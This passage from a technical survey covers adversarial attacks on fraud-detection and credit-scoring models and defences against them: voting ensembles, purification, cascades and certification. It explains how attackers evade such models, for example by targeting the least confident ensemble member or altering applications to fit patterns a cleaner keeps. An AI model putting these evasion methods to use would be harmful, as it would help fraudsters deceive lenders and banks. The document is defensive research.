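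A hard vote, like a decision tree, is more difficult to attack because a small change to the input usually leaves the vote count the same, so there is no gradient to follow. Devvrit, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Voting based ensemble improves robustness of defensive models*, devised several ways around this. At each step, the most effective attack finds the least confident of the models that still give the right answer, and changes the input to fool that model. If three models score a fraudulent payment at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6, the attack first targets the model at 0.6, and then whichever of the other two is less confident. Once two scores are below 0.5, the payment goes through, whatever the third model's score.

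One robust model is not enough to protect a majority vote. In *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, the undefended network STG withstood the CAA attack far better than RLN or VIME. If these three models voted, an attacker could ignore STG and look for records that fool the other two.

Devvrit and colleagues tested their attacks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. They combined three networks trained against attacks, one with ordinary PGD training, one with TRADES, and one with a related method called MART. The next table gives the share of images that the three-model vote still classified correctly. FAB is an attack that searches for the smallest successful change, C&W is another gradient-based attack, and AutoAttack here means two improved versions of PGD.

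| Attack on the same vote | Images still correct |
|---|---|
| FAB on the summed outputs | 77.1% |
| AutoAttack on the summed outputs | 65.2% |
| C&W on every pair of members | 60.6% |
| AutoAttack on the weakest member at each step | 57.3% |

Until then, researchers had attacked hard votes only by treating them as a sum of the members' outputs. Under the strongest attack of that kind, a version of PGD, this vote still classified 63.2% of images correctly, so relying on that attack would have overstated the vote's robustness by about 6 percentage points.

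Even so, the vote's 57.3% accuracy was better than the best single network's 54.9%. Summing the three networks' outputs instead of counting votes lowered accuracy to 51.9%. On the images that attacked the sum, the TRADES and MART networks were still right about two-thirds of the time, but the PGD network gave wrong answers with such high confidence that it often decided the total. Choosing the best three of seven networks raised the vote's accuracy to 59.8%, but the strongest of the three scored 57.6% alone. Voting gave only a small gain, and it did so with networks that were already adversarially trained.

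Voting also has an advantage on these images that it lacks on fraud data. With ten classes, two fooled networks may give different wrong answers and so fail to form a majority. A fraud model can give only one wrong answer for a fraudulent payment, so two fooled models always agree.

### Training for diversity

Training for diversity is meant to make the models fail under different changes to the input. A firm can give them different data, features or training objectives, or add a term to the loss that penalises similar behaviour.

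Devvrit and colleagues measured diversity by attacking pairs of networks separately and comparing the directions of the changes. A cosine of 1 means the two attacks made the same change, apart from its size, and 0 means the changes had nothing in common. Under the PGD attack, two TRADES networks had an average cosine of 0.485, and a TRADES network paired with a PGD-trained one had 0.20. The researchers attribute the lower cosine to the different training objectives. But two PGD-trained networks had a cosine of only 0.24, so the objective isn't the only cause.

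Three earlier ensembles whose networks were designed to differ were among the defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke in 2020. One mixed networks with different numerical precision, and another borrowed ideas from error-correcting codes. The third, by Pang and colleagues, used a loss that makes networks disagree about how likely each wrong class is. That idea can't work in a two-class fraud model, where the single wrong class gets whatever probability is left over.

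In credit scoring, diversity also conflicts with accuracy. A model that doesn't react to a higher stated income would break the pattern in the lender's example, but it would lose useful information about honest applicants. Building some members entirely from fields that applicants can't change might be more promising, but those members would have to form a majority, or the attacker could outvote them.

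### Three meanings of "ensemble" in fraud research

Studies use the word "ensemble" for different systems. XGBoost is an ensemble of trees, but the trees don't vote. Each one corrects the errors of those before it, so they aren't independent checks. A random forest comes closer to a vote, because it trains each tree on a different random sample. But all its trees draw on the same set of features, and MOEVA found feasible loan applications that fooled a random forest.

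A second kind of ensemble combines different types of model. In FraudBench, Zeng and colleagues averaged the scores of a logistic regression, an XGBoost model and a neural network. Under an unconstrained query attack, the ensemble's PR-AUC was between the neural network's and XGBoost's on all four datasets, so it never did better than its best member. This is a fair test of voting in one respect, because the attack targeted the averaged score.

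In the bank-transfer simulations by Paladini and colleagues, adversarial training protected a random forest well against a black-box attacker but did little for a random forest combined with an anomaly detector. Adding the second model had made the bank much harder to protect. Maniscalchi (2023), in a thesis from the same university, tested six standard fraud-detection algorithms and two ensemble methods against simulated fraudsters who followed three different policies. (The thesis also calls its framework FraudBench, but it is a separate project from the 2026 benchmark.)

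The third kind combines models that have each had adversarial training, as in the photograph study. The closest recent study on tabular data, *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (2026), combined adversarially trained LightGBM models (boosted trees) to detect network intrusions. The ensemble was the strongest defence in the study, but the attacks were transferred from other models. An attacker who could query the ensemble might do considerably better.

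*Deep Neural Mobile Networking* (2020), a thesis, did test attacks that targeted the vote. Three neural networks of different designs voted on whether network traffic was malicious. Every attack succeeded less often against the vote than against the individual networks. But a small set of altered samples got past all three networks at once, so neither a majority rule nor a unanimity rule would have stopped them.

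### Certifying the whole vote

A failed attack shows only that one method of attack didn't work. A certificate for the combined decision would cover every attack within the stated limits, including attacks on several models at once.

Jonas and Evans calculated such certificates in 2020 for networks that read handwritten digits. They made the networks diverse by training each one to protect certain digits. A network trained to protect even digits had certified correct answers for 77.5% of even digits, but for only 38.0% of all digits. A single network trained to protect every digit reached 72.7% overall. Averaging the outputs of two specialised networks raised the overall figure to 78.1%, and averaging ten raised it to 85.6%.

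They also proved that a certificate for an average extends to the unanimity rule. If the average fraud score stays above 0.5 whatever the attacker does, at least one model must still score the payment above 0.5, so the models can't unanimously approve it. Specialising by class makes little sense for a bank, though, because the attack that matters most is making fraud look honest. The models would have to specialise in different kinds of fraud instead.

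*CEAR* (Certified Ensemble Adversarial Robustness), by Sadig, Maleki and colleagues (2026), certifies a vote among five image networks. It trains the networks on images with random noise added, and varies the amount of noise to make the networks less alike. Each network learns from the probabilities that another network, the teacher, gives to every class. These show, for instance, that a picture of a cat looks more like a dog than a lorry. CEAR adds noise to the input again when the networks vote.

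CEAR can combine its five networks' answers in two ways. One gives more weight to networks that did well on separate validation images. The other uses the geometric median, the set of probabilities with the smallest total distance from all five answers, which limits the influence of any one extreme answer. To obtain a certificate, CEAR runs the whole vote on many noisy copies of an image and uses how often the same answer wins to calculate a safe distance.

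The table compares the weighted version with a single network and with SWEEN, an earlier certified ensemble. It gives the percentage of images that each method classified correctly with a certificate out to the stated L2 distance. (TinyImageNet is a harder set of photographs with more classes.)

| | CIFAR-10, distance 0.5 | CIFAR-10, distance 1.0 | TinyImageNet, distance 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 37 | 11 | 13 |
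| SWEEN | 46 | 16 | 18 |
| CEAR, same noise for all | 47 | 15 | 24 |
| CEAR, varied noise | 49 | 20 | 26 |

Varying the noise adds between 2 and 5 points here, but it lowered the scores at the shortest CIFAR-10 distances. The median version with equal noise did best at a distance of 0.5, where it certified 51% of images, and at 1.0, where it certified only 25%, using a lower noise level than the one in the table. Five networks take 162 seconds to process 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, compared with 33 for one, which could matter to a payment firm that has to decide while the customer waits.

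The attack results are weaker evidence than the certificates. Sadig and colleagues report that attacks succeeded 96.6% of the time against the single network and 46.0% against the CEAR ensemble. But they attacked the single network directly, while for CEAR they attacked one member at a time and measured how well the result worked on the others. They also left out Square Attack, the part of the standard AutoAttack suite that doesn't use gradients, although CEAR deliberately uses noise to obscure gradients. They accept that obscuring gradients can give a false sense of security and say this is why they added certification.

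### How a cascade loses its guarantee

Another way to combine certified models is a cascade, which runs them in turn, returns the first answer that a model can certify, and treats that answer as certified. If no model can certify its answer, the cascade returns the last model's answer without a certificate. Mangal, Wang and colleagues (2022) proved in *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* that the cascade's certificate can be false even when every model's certificate is true.

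An example with one feature shows how. Model A labels a payment as fraud if its scaled amount is above 0.55, and model B does so above 0.35. Each can certify a decision if the amount is more than 0.1 from its own cut-off. A thief tries a payment at 0.50. Model A labels it honest, but the amount is too close to model A's cut-off to certify that, so the cascade moves on to model B, which certifies the payment as fraud. The cascade therefore certifies that no change of up to 0.1 will alter the decision. The thief lowers the amount to 0.42. Model A can now certify the payment as honest, so the cascade approves it without running model B. Model B would still have labelled the payment as fraud, so its own certificate was correct.

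Mangal and colleagues built an attack that searches for these gaps and tried it on existing cascades of image networks. One cascade gave correct answers marked as certified for 96.3% of handwritten digits. The attack found a counterexample for 88.7% of those, and only 11.2% of all the digits stayed correct. The best single network in that cascade had valid certificates for 95.5% of the digits. On CIFAR-10, the attack broke only 3% to 18% of the certified answers.

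The paper claims that a cascade's accuracy under attack is almost always below the certified accuracy of its best member. Its results show this in only 7 of 15 cases, all involving handwritten digits. In the other cases, the cascade may be more robust than a single network, but its certificate can't prove it.

A vote can keep the guarantee if the count distinguishes certified votes from uncertified ones. Mangal and colleagues certify the winning answer only if its certified votes outnumber all the uncertified votes plus the certified votes for any rival answer. Only the uncertified models can change their answers within the permitted change to the input, so the rule counts all their votes for the rival. With three equally weighted models, two certified votes for fraud are enough, because the third model can't outvote them. One certified vote is not enough if the other two are uncertified,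 even if all three models currently agree.

Mangal and colleagues give an example in which three models each have certified correct answers for 50 of 100 records, and their majority vote has certified correct answers for 75. This is the best possible result, and it requires exactly two models to cover each of those 75 records. If all three models cover the same 25 records and each covers a different 25 of the rest, the vote can certify only 25. In their first experiments, the researchers found it difficult to improve on single models with realistic data, because the models need to differ but still overlap enough to form certified majorities.

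## Can an altered record be cleaned before it is scored?

Purification passes each record through a cleaner to undo the attacker's change before the classifier scores it. The firm doesn't have to retrain its classifier, so the method suits tree models as well as neural networks. Most cleaners also need no examples of attacks, but they can only detect changes that make a record look unusual. When an applicant overstates income by $4,000, they can miss it because the record looks much like thousands of honest ones.

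### Capping extreme values

The simplest way to clean a record is to clip each field. The firm calculates the field's average and standard deviation in its training data, then moves any value more than three standard deviations from the average to the nearer limit. For example, an income five standard deviations above the average is reduced to three standard deviations above it.

Clipping features at 3 standard deviations from the mean does little to stop small attacks. If an attacker moves a feature from 1.5 to 1.6 or 1.4, it stays well within the limits. The attacker would have to raise it by more than 1.5, fifteen times a budget of 0.1, before clipping had any effect. If a feature follows a normal distribution, only about 0.1% of records lie just inside a limit, close enough for a change of 0.1 to cross it. Even then, part of the change can survive, since a value moved from 2.95 to 3.05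 is clipped to 3.00, not restored to 2.95. Clipping also makes a payment 5 standard deviations above average look the same as one 50 above, although the larger payment may be far more suspicious.

Input validation goes further and checks each record against the rules of the data, such as valid categories and consistent arithmetic. It stops absurd records, like the intrusion-detection records with 247,739 in a column that should hold 0 or 1. But it can't stop attacks like MOEVA, which build the same rules into their search for adversarial examples. Zeng and colleagues' FraudBench compares input validation with other defences.

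### Restoring a record with an autoencoder

An autoencoder is a neural network that squeezes a record into fewer numbers and then rebuilds the record from them. A denoising autoencoder learns to rebuild a clean record from a corrupted one. Kalaria, Hazra and Chakrabarti (2022), in *Towards Adversarial Purification using Denoising AutoEncoders*, train theirs on images with a squared-error loss:

loss = average of ‖g(x + σn) − x‖²

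Here x is the clean input, n is random noise, and g is the autoencoder. The amount of noise, σ, varies at random up to a maximum, so the network doesn't specialise in one level. A lender could train the same kind of network on past applications, pass each new application through it and score the output.

Suppose the lender's customers with above-average incomes tend to have debt ratios equally far below average, and vice versa. An autoencoder that compresses the two fields into one number can learn this pattern. In the simplest case, it replaces income a and debt ratio b with the nearest pair that fits the pattern, (a − b)/2 and (b − a)/2. The lender's model has the same weights as before (−1.2 and +0.8, with a constant of −0.30) and refuses anyone with a z of 0 or more.

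| Application | Income, debt ratio | z, no cleaner | After cleaning | z, cleaned | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True record | −0.2, +0.2 | 0.10 | −0.2, +0.2 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Income raised 0.1, debt lowered 0.1 | −0.1, +0.1 | −0.10 | −0.1, +0.1 | −0.10 | 0 |
| Income raised 0.2 | 0.0, +0.2 | −0.14 | −0.1, +0.1 | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| Both raised 0.3 | +0.1, +0.5 | −0.02 | −0.2, +0.2 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
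| A different, honest applicant | −0.4, 0.0 | 0.18 | −0.2, +0.2 | 0.10 | 0.04 |

The last column is the average squared difference between the record and its cleaned version. The cleaner fully undoes the attack that raised both fields, because that combination is rare among the lender's customers. It leaves the original attack unchanged, because higher income with lower debt fits the pattern perfectly. When the applicant overstates only income, the cleaner removes half of the overstatement but also lowers the debt ratio, which the applicant had not changed, and the lender still accepts.

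Real autoencoders are more complicated but have the same problem. The credit model recognises good borrowers by a pattern of high income and low debt. A useful cleaner has to preserve that pattern, but the best attack alters records to follow the same pattern.

*Adversarial Detection and Correction by Matching Prediction Distributions (2020)* identifies a related flaw in squared error. An autoencoder trained to minimise it can copy an altered input so closely that the alteration still fools the classifier. The method instead trains the autoencoder to preserve the classifier's predicted probabilities. It then compares the classifier's predictions before and after reconstruction, and treats a large difference as a sign of attack.

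On handwritten digits, Kalaria and colleagues' undefended network classified 12.9% of images correctly under PGD. Passing the images through the autoencoder raised this to 91.2%, and instead adjusting each image in 15 small steps to reduce its reconstruction error raised it to 95.1%. The attacker in these tests knew the classifier but not the cleaner, though the researchers report that their method also withstood an adaptive attack of their own. They argue that the stepwise version is hard to attack because it isn't differentiable, which sounds more like gradient masking than robustness. *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) lists four earlier input-cleaning defences, including an autoencoder from 2017, and reports that stronger attacks broke all of them.

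### Rejecting records that rebuild badly

A firm can also use the autoencoder as a check, and reject a record or send it to an investigator if the network rebuilds it badly:

reject if (1/n) Σ (xⱼ − x̂ⱼ)² > τ

The record has n fields, xⱼ is the value of field j, and x̂ⱼ is its rebuilt value. The firm sets τ using clean records, for instance so that the rule rejects 1% of them. Unlike the detector that Fursov and colleagues trained on altered purchase histories, this rule needs no examples of attacks.

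With τ = 0.02, the lender above would reject the application with both fields raised (error 0.09). It would also reject the honest applicant with low income and average debt (error 0.04), but not the applicant who overstated income by 0.2 (error 0.01) or the one who altered both fields to fit the pattern (error 0).

A low error doesn't even mean the record is near the training data. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (2025) shows that autoencoders can rebuild points far from their training data with no error. The lender's autoencoder would do this for a record with an income 10 standard deviations above average and a debt ratio 10 below. The paper warns that evasion attacks can exploit regions where this happens.

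Research on payment fraud uses reconstruction mainly to find fraud, not to clean records. *Credit Card Fraud Detection Using Autoencoder Neural Network* (2019) trains its network to minimise half the squared reconstruction error, averaged over the records. *FRAUDability* (2023) applies the rejection rule to sequences of a customer's transactions and labels any sequence above the threshold as fraud. It then attacks this detector with FGSM and an iterative version, using the detector's own loss, so the simulated attacker knows what to avoid. The attacker can maximise profit or delay detection as long as possible by stealing less at a time. These attacks are a suitable test of a reconstruction-based defence, though the study was designed to estimate which customers are most susceptible to fraud.

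### Adding noise and taking it away

Diffusion purification deliberately corrupts the record first. A diffusion model is a generative model that learns to turn random noise into realistic data by removing the noise in many small steps. To clean a record, the firm adds a moderate amount of noise and then runs the model's removal steps:

noisy record = √(1 − v) · x + √v · n

The variance of the added noise is v. With v = 0.025, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.16, or about $6,300 on the lender's income scale. That is more than the $4,000 the applicant added, so the noisy versions of the true and false incomes overlap heavily. As the model removes the noise, it moves the record towards combinations of values that were common in its training data, which may undo much of the applicant's change.

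But an honest applicant who really earns that extra $4,000 has the same record as the liar, so the noise hides the real $4,000 too. Adding more noise removes more of the attack, but also more of the information the lender needs. In *NADD*, a study of image classifiers, Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026) call it a purification error when the model restores an input into the wrong class. In *ADBM*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2024) tried to reduce this trade-off by training a diffusion model to turn a noisy attacked image directly into the clean original. That training requires attacked examples, so the cleaner is no longer independent of the attack.

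### Turning a rare fraud into an honest payment

Purification errors are a particular danger in fraud detection. Suppose 0.17% of payments are fraudulent, and a fraud is 100 times more likely than an honest payment to produce a certain noisy record. Honest payments outnumber frauds by about 587 to 1, so the chance that this record came from a fraud is 100 / (100 + 587), or about 15%. A diffusion model that had learned the data perfectly would restore records in proportion to these odds, so it would turn this one into an honest payment about 85% of the time.

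A classifier can allow for low odds of fraud by using a low threshold, since a fraud score of 0.15 may be enough to block a payment. But the cleaner selects a version of the record before the threshold applies, and the classifier then scores a record that looks honest.

The firm could train the diffusion model on equal numbers of frauds and honest payments. The model would then restore this record as a fraud 99% of the time, but it would also turn many slightly unusual honest payments into frauds. There may also be too few frauds to learn from. *OTAD* (2024) notes that good generative models are hard to train on small datasets, and doubts that purification works for every kind of data. *Black-box model risk in finance* (Cohen, Snow and Szpruch, 2021) describes the same bias towards common outcomes in models for pricing and hedging derivatives.

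### Categories, linked fields and reasons for refusal

Ordinary noise can leave fractions in category columns that should hold 0 or 1. *Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data* (2026) explains that diffusion models for tables avoid this by replacing the category at random or hiding it. The network then estimates the probability of each option. TabDDPM does this for categories and uses ordinary noise for numbers. TabSyn instead converts the whole record into a list of continuous numbers and adds noise to those.

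A cleaner built this way would always return a real category, but it might be the wrong one. If it hides the loan's purpose and predicts it from the other fields, it discards the applicant's answer whether or not it was true.

Cleaning can also make linked fields inconsistent. For the 36-month loan of 10,000 with an instalment of 332.14, a cleaner might return a loan of 9,900 and an instalment of 331, although the formula gives 328.82 for a loan of 9,900. The instalment can be recalculated with the formula afterwards, but a card's 24-hour totals can't be repaired this way.

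The lender should probably also stop the cleaner from changing fields that applicants can't alter, such as credit-bureau data, since any change there only adds error. The cleaner would then use those fields to restore the others. In the extreme case, it would replace stated income with the income predicted from the bureau data, which is much the same as leaving stated income out of the model.

Cleaning can change the explanation for a decision even when the decision stays the same. The honest applicant in the table has low income and an exactly average debt ratio. Before cleaning, income contributes 0.48 to z and debt contributes nothing. After cleaning, income contributes 0.24 and debt 0.16. The lender refuses the loan either way, but after cleaning it would give debt as one of the reasons. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give refused applicants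 specific reasons. Niewzwaag and colleagues list that law among those that apply to credit models, along with the European Union's AI Act, which requires explainability and human oversight.

Lenders often explain complicated models with SHAP, a method that divides a model's score among the fields of the record. Baviskar used SHAP values to measure how stable explanations remain when an attacker alters the records. A lender that cleans its inputs would need to check in the same way whether cleaning changes the explanations for honest applications.

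### Attacking the cleaner and the classifier together

An adaptive attacker treats the cleaner and the classifier as one model. In the lender's example, substituting the cleaned values into the score gives

z = −1.2 × (a − b)/2 + 0.8 × (b − a)/2 − 0.30 = −a + b − 0.30

The combined system is a logistic regression with weights of −1.0 and +1.0, so raising income by 0.1 and lowering debt by 0.1 still reduces z by 0.2, as it did without the cleaner.

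For neural networks, the attacker runs PGD through both the cleaner and the scoring model. Athalye and colleagues' shortcut leaves the cleaner out of the gradient calculation. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) confirms that the shortcut works well against simple image filters and compression. It works much less well against diffusion models, because they make large changes even to clean images. A diffusion cleaner that withstands the shortcut may therefore only have been tested with a weak attack.

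The attacker's better option is to calculate the gradient through every noise-removal step, which takes a lot of memory. If the cleaner adds random noise, the attacker also has to average the gradient over many runs.

A simpler reason to test random cleaning repeatedly is that an altered application might get through on one run and fail on the next. If it gets through 30% of the time, someone who can submit it five times has an 83% chance of at least one acceptance (1 − 0.7⁵). A lender could reuse the same random numbers for each applicant, but would give up some of the unpredictability that the defence depends on.

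### How better attacks lowered the image results

Nie and colleagues introduced DiffPure, the best-known diffusion cleaner, in 2022. They tested it with attacks that used gradients from the adjoint method, which saves memory by solving the cleaning process numerically in reverse. Numerical errors can weaken these attacks. In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023), Lee and Kim instead used fewer noise-removal steps so they could calculate gradients through the process directly. They tested DiffPure and three other cleaners on CIFAR-10 photographs. The table gives the percentage of attacked images that each system still classified correctly.

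| Cleaner | Earlier type of attack | Lee and Kim's attack |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 74.38 | 46.84 |
| GDMP | 75.59 | 24.06 |
| ADP | 66.91 | 33.48 |
| DISCO | 47.18 | 0.00 |

The results depended on the choice of attack as well as the gradient. DiffPure's accuracy was 63.60% under AutoAttack, the standard suite of attacks, almost 17 points higher than under PGD with averaging. Another method, SODEF, reduced accuracy under AutoAttack from 53.69% for the classifier alone to 49.28% with SODEF in front of it.

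Later research supports the lower figures. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites another re-evaluation that put DiffPure at 45.83%, and says researchers still disagree about how to treat randomness in these tests. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) gave the attacker the random numbers the cleaner would use. It concludes that these cleaners resist attacks mainly because randomness hides the best attack direction, and that they have little ability to remove the change itself. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* reports that purification usually smooths an attack's effect and rarely restores the original response.

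*PurSAMERE* (2026) removes the randomness by using a cleaner that always gives the same output for the same input, so testing takes much less computation. The paper reports better robustness than existing cleaners, even when the attacker knows everything about the system. However, its adaptive attack uses approximate gradients, so an attack with more exact gradients could lower the score.

Testing random cleaners properly takes a lot of computation. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) uses 200 PGD steps with 20 random runs for each, or 4,000 runs of the cleaner per image. NADD, which is unusually fast, takes 1.08 seconds to process one image from ImageNet, a large photograph collection. At that speed, 4,000 runs in sequence would take 72 minutes, not counting the time to calculate gradients. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) aims to make exact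 gradients practical to compute, and finds random cleaners particularly vulnerable to attacks that use them.

Nguyen and colleagues report that NADD classifies 44.23% of attacked ImageNet photographs correctly, which they say is the best result so far. The figure may be too high because they measured it with AutoAttack, although NADD's shorter process makes it practical to compute full gradients.

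The result most relevant to finance may come from DiffBreak (Kassis and colleagues, 2025), an attack that doesn't use an ordinary perturbation budget. It makes smooth changes that resemble the natural variation in photographs, so a cleaner is unlikely to remove them. *TARO* (2026) tested it on CIFAR-10, where two standard diffusion cleaners fell to 0.0% and TARO's own cleaner did substantially better. A feasible loan application has the same advantage as these images because it also looks like real data.

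### The nearest tabular evidence: network intrusion detection

*Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification for Intrusion Detection* (Merzouk, Beurier and colleagues, 2024) tested diffusion purification on network traffic records. Like payment records, these are tabular, and someone may try to disguise a malicious one. A neural network classified each record as benign or malicious, and the researchers attacked it with FGSM at ε = 0.03.

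The attack cut accuracy from 86% to 2%. Adding noise over 44 steps and then removing it over another 44 raised accuracy on attacked records to 78%, but lowered accuracy on clean records to 80%. The cleaner also worked against four other attacks. On the newer of the two datasets, the best accuracy ranged from 73.9% under the Carlini–Wagner attack to 81.3% under DeepFool.

Those are large gains, but the researchers altered the records to fool the classifier alone and cleaned them afterwards, so the attacks weren't designed to get past the cleaner. The image results suggest that an attack on both together would be much more effective.

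The researchers also chose the number of steps that gave the highest accuracy on the attacked test records. That number depended on the attack and its size, which a real firm wouldn't know in advance. They let the attacker change every feature, and they judged the cleaned records by whether the detector classified them correctly, not by whether they were still valid traffic.

The loss of accuracy on clean records matters more in finance. On these figures, cleaning improves overall accuracy only if attackers alter more than about 7% of all records. In card data where 0.17% of payments are fraudulent, altered frauds could not reach that share. A bank would give more weight to a missed fraud than to a false alarm, but cleaning would still cause many more mistakes on honest payments.

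### Sending suspect applications to a different model

Straus, Andreev and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining to defend*, developed a defence for peer-to-peer lending that avoids most of the problems of cleaning because it doesn't change the application. The defence uses two credit models, one ordinary and one adversarially trained. A switch based on SHAP values checks applications for signs of alteration, then sends suspect ones to the adversarially trained model and the rest to the ordinary one.

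The switch raised ROC AUC on clean data by 0.0541 compared with adversarial training alone, with identical robustness under attack. The gain comes from letting the more accurate model handle applications that appear unaltered, so adversarial training alone had probably lowered ROC AUC on clean data by at least that much. A later study from the same university, by Niewzwaag and colleagues, found a much smaller loss for its transformer, so adding a switch there would bring little improvement.

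Identical robustness implies that the switch sent the stronger model essentially every attacked application for which the choice of model mattered. That is much easier when the attacks aren't designed to avoid the switch. An adaptive attacker would look for an application that fools the ordinary model but has normal SHAP values, so that the switch never sends it to the adversarially trained model. Niewzwaag and colleagues cite the defence as evidence that robustness and accountability can go together. The defence does at least let the lender explain each decision using the figures the applicant submitted, although two applicants with similar figures may get decisions from different models.

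## What can be proved about a neural network's decision?

A certificate is a proof that no permitted change to a record can alter the model's decision on it. If f(x) is the decision on record x, and S(x) is the set of records the attacker could submit in its place, the certificate states that

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in S(x)

An attack searches the set S(x) for a record that changes the decision. If the search fails, such a record may still exist, and a better attack might find it. A certificate proves that no record in S(x) changes the decision, so it holds even if the attacker knows everything about the model. By contrast, the robustness that Niewzwaag and colleagues report for their credit models depends on which attacks they tried.

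### Certified accuracy

Certified accuracy is the share of test records that a model classifies correctly and whose classification the lender can certify. Suppose a credit model refuses 70 of 100 bad loans. An attack gets 20 of those approved, and the lender can certify the refusal of 30 of the other 50. Against the best possible attack, the model would refuse between 30 and 50 of the bad loans. The other 20 refusals withstood this attack but can't be certified, so a better attack might overturn some or all of them.

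A certificate proves that a decision is stable, but the decision may still be wrong. If a model approves a borrower who will default, the lender may be able to prove that the model would also approve every slightly altered version of the application. Certified accuracy counts only decisions that are both correct and certified, but like ordinary accuracy, it can be misleading when fraud is rare. A model that approves every card payment would have nearly perfect certified accuracy, because its decision never changes and few payments are fraudulent. The share of frauds that the model catches with a certified decision would be more informative.

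Cohen and colleagues noted in 2021 that provable defences are supported by theory as well as experiments, but warned that these defences cover only a limited number of attacks. For example, a certificate that covers altered applications does not protect against poisoned training data.

### Starting with a linear score

For a linear model with weights wⱼ, the limit on how far changes of up to ε can shift the score z gives the proof in one line:

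z − ε Σ|wⱼ| ≤ z′ ≤ z + ε Σ|wⱼ|

For the lender from the earlier example, the shift is at most 0.2 when ε = 0.1. The applicant with z = 0.10 could drop below the threshold of 0, so the lender can't certify this refusal. An applicant with z = 0.50 could drop no lower than 0.30, so the refusal is certain to stand.

These bounds are exact for a linear model, so whenever the lender can't certify a decision, some change within the budget reverses it or brings it to the threshold.

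### Carrying intervals through a network

A neural network repeats this kind of weighted sum in layers, with a simple non-linear function in between. A common choice is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves the rest alone. Interval bound propagation gives each input a lower and an upper bound, then calculates bounds for every value in the next layer until it reaches the final score. For a weighted sum with constant b, the lower bound is

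lower = b + Σ (positive weight × lower input) + Σ (negative weight × upper input)

The formula for the upper bound swaps the lower and upper inputs. ReLU then raises any negative bound to 0. If the final interval lies entirely on one side of the decision threshold, the firm has a certificate. The calculation takes roughly as much computation as running the network twice.

*Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (Ma, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of where the method loses precision. The network has two inputs, x₁ between 0 and 8 and x₂ between −1 and 1.

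| Value | Calculation | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sum | x₁ + 6x₂ | −6 | 14 |
| Second sum | x₁ − 6x₂ | −6 | 14 |
| h₁, first sum after ReLU | | 0 | 14 |
| h₂, second sum after ReLU | | 0 | 14 |
| Output | 1 − 0.1h₁ − 0.1h₂ | −1.8 | 1 |

The lowest output the network can produce is −0.6. To reach −1.8, both h₁ and h₂ would have to be 14, but the first needs x₂ = 1 and the second needs x₂ = −1. Interval arithmetic treats h₁ and h₂ as independent, although both depend on the same input. At each further layer, the calculation starts from intervals that are already too wide and again treats them as independent, so the bounds usually get looser with depth.

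Loose bounds can leave a firm without a certificate it should have had. If the constant in the output were 2 instead of 1 and the decision threshold were 0, the true minimum would be 0.4, so the decision could never change. But the interval method would give a minimum of −0.8, so it could not certify the decision.

One remedy is to bound each value by a linear function of the inputs. In this example, h₁ is at most 0.7(x₁ + 6x₂) + 4.2 and h₂ is at most 0.7(x₁ − 6x₂) + 4.2. Adding these bounds cancels x₂ and limits h₁ + h₂ to 19.6. The output is then at least 2 − 1.96 = 0.04, which is just enough for a certificate.

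A firm can also train the network to be easier to certify. Ma and colleagues add the width of the intervals to the training loss, aiming to narrow them while preserving accuracy. Exact solvers avoid loose bounds for ReLU networks, but their worst-case running time grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

### Voting among noisy copies

Randomised smoothing needs no knowledge of the network's layers. The firm makes many copies of the record, adds Gaussian noise to each, classifies them all and takes the most common answer. A small change to the record shifts the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, so most of the classifications should stay the same.

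With two possible decisions, the certificate covers every change with an L2 size below

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and p is a lower confidence bound on the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning answer. Φ⁻¹(p) is the value below which a share p of a standard normal distribution lies. For p = 0.9 this is 1.28, so with σ = 0.25 the radius R is 0.32. If one standard deviation of income is $60,000 and nothing else changes, the decision will stay the same for any change in income of less than about $19,200. At the earlier lender, where a standard deviation is $40,000, the limit is about $12,800. If an applicant changes income and the debt ratio by the same number of standard deviations, the limit is about 0.23 for each.

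Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, set out the reasoning behind the formula. If the record moves by a distance δ, the winning share can fall no lower than

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − δ/σ)

Suppose the model picks the winning class with probability 0.9 when Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ = 0.25 is added to the input. That probability is still at least 0.81 after the input moves by 0.1, and at least 0.68 after it moves by 0.2. The input must move by 0.32 before the probability can fall to 0.5, where the vote could go to another class.

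For the lender's logistic regression, smoothing gives a radius equal to the applicant's distance from the decision boundary. The applicant with z = 0.10 is 0.069 from the boundary in L2 distance. The model would refuse about 61% of noisy copies of this application, and the smoothing formula converts that share into a radius of 0.069. The applicant's actual change had an L2 size of 0.141, well outside that radius.

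### The cost of counting votes

The firm can only estimate the winning probability from a sample, so it uses a lower confidence bound. Sadig and colleagues use one batch of noisy copies to pick the answer and a second batch to estimate how often it wins. If the lower bound is 0.5 or less, the procedure abstains, and a lender could send the application to a loan officer.

*(De-)Randomized Smoothing for Decision Stump Ensembles* (Horváth, Müller and colleagues, 2022) gives the usual sample as 100,000 noisy copies per record, with a 0.1% risk that the confidence bound is too high. The sample size also limits the radius that can be certified. With σ = 0.25 and the same risk, 1,000 copies can certify a radius of at most 0.62, even if the model classifies them all the same way. Using 100,000 copies raises that limit only to 0.95.

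The certificate applies to the vote, not to the original network. The firm therefore has to make its real decisions by adding noise and counting votes, which usually reduces accuracy somewhat. In the example above, noise with σ = 0.25 blurs a typical income by $15,000. A larger σ allows a larger certified radius but makes good and bad borrowers harder to tell apart.

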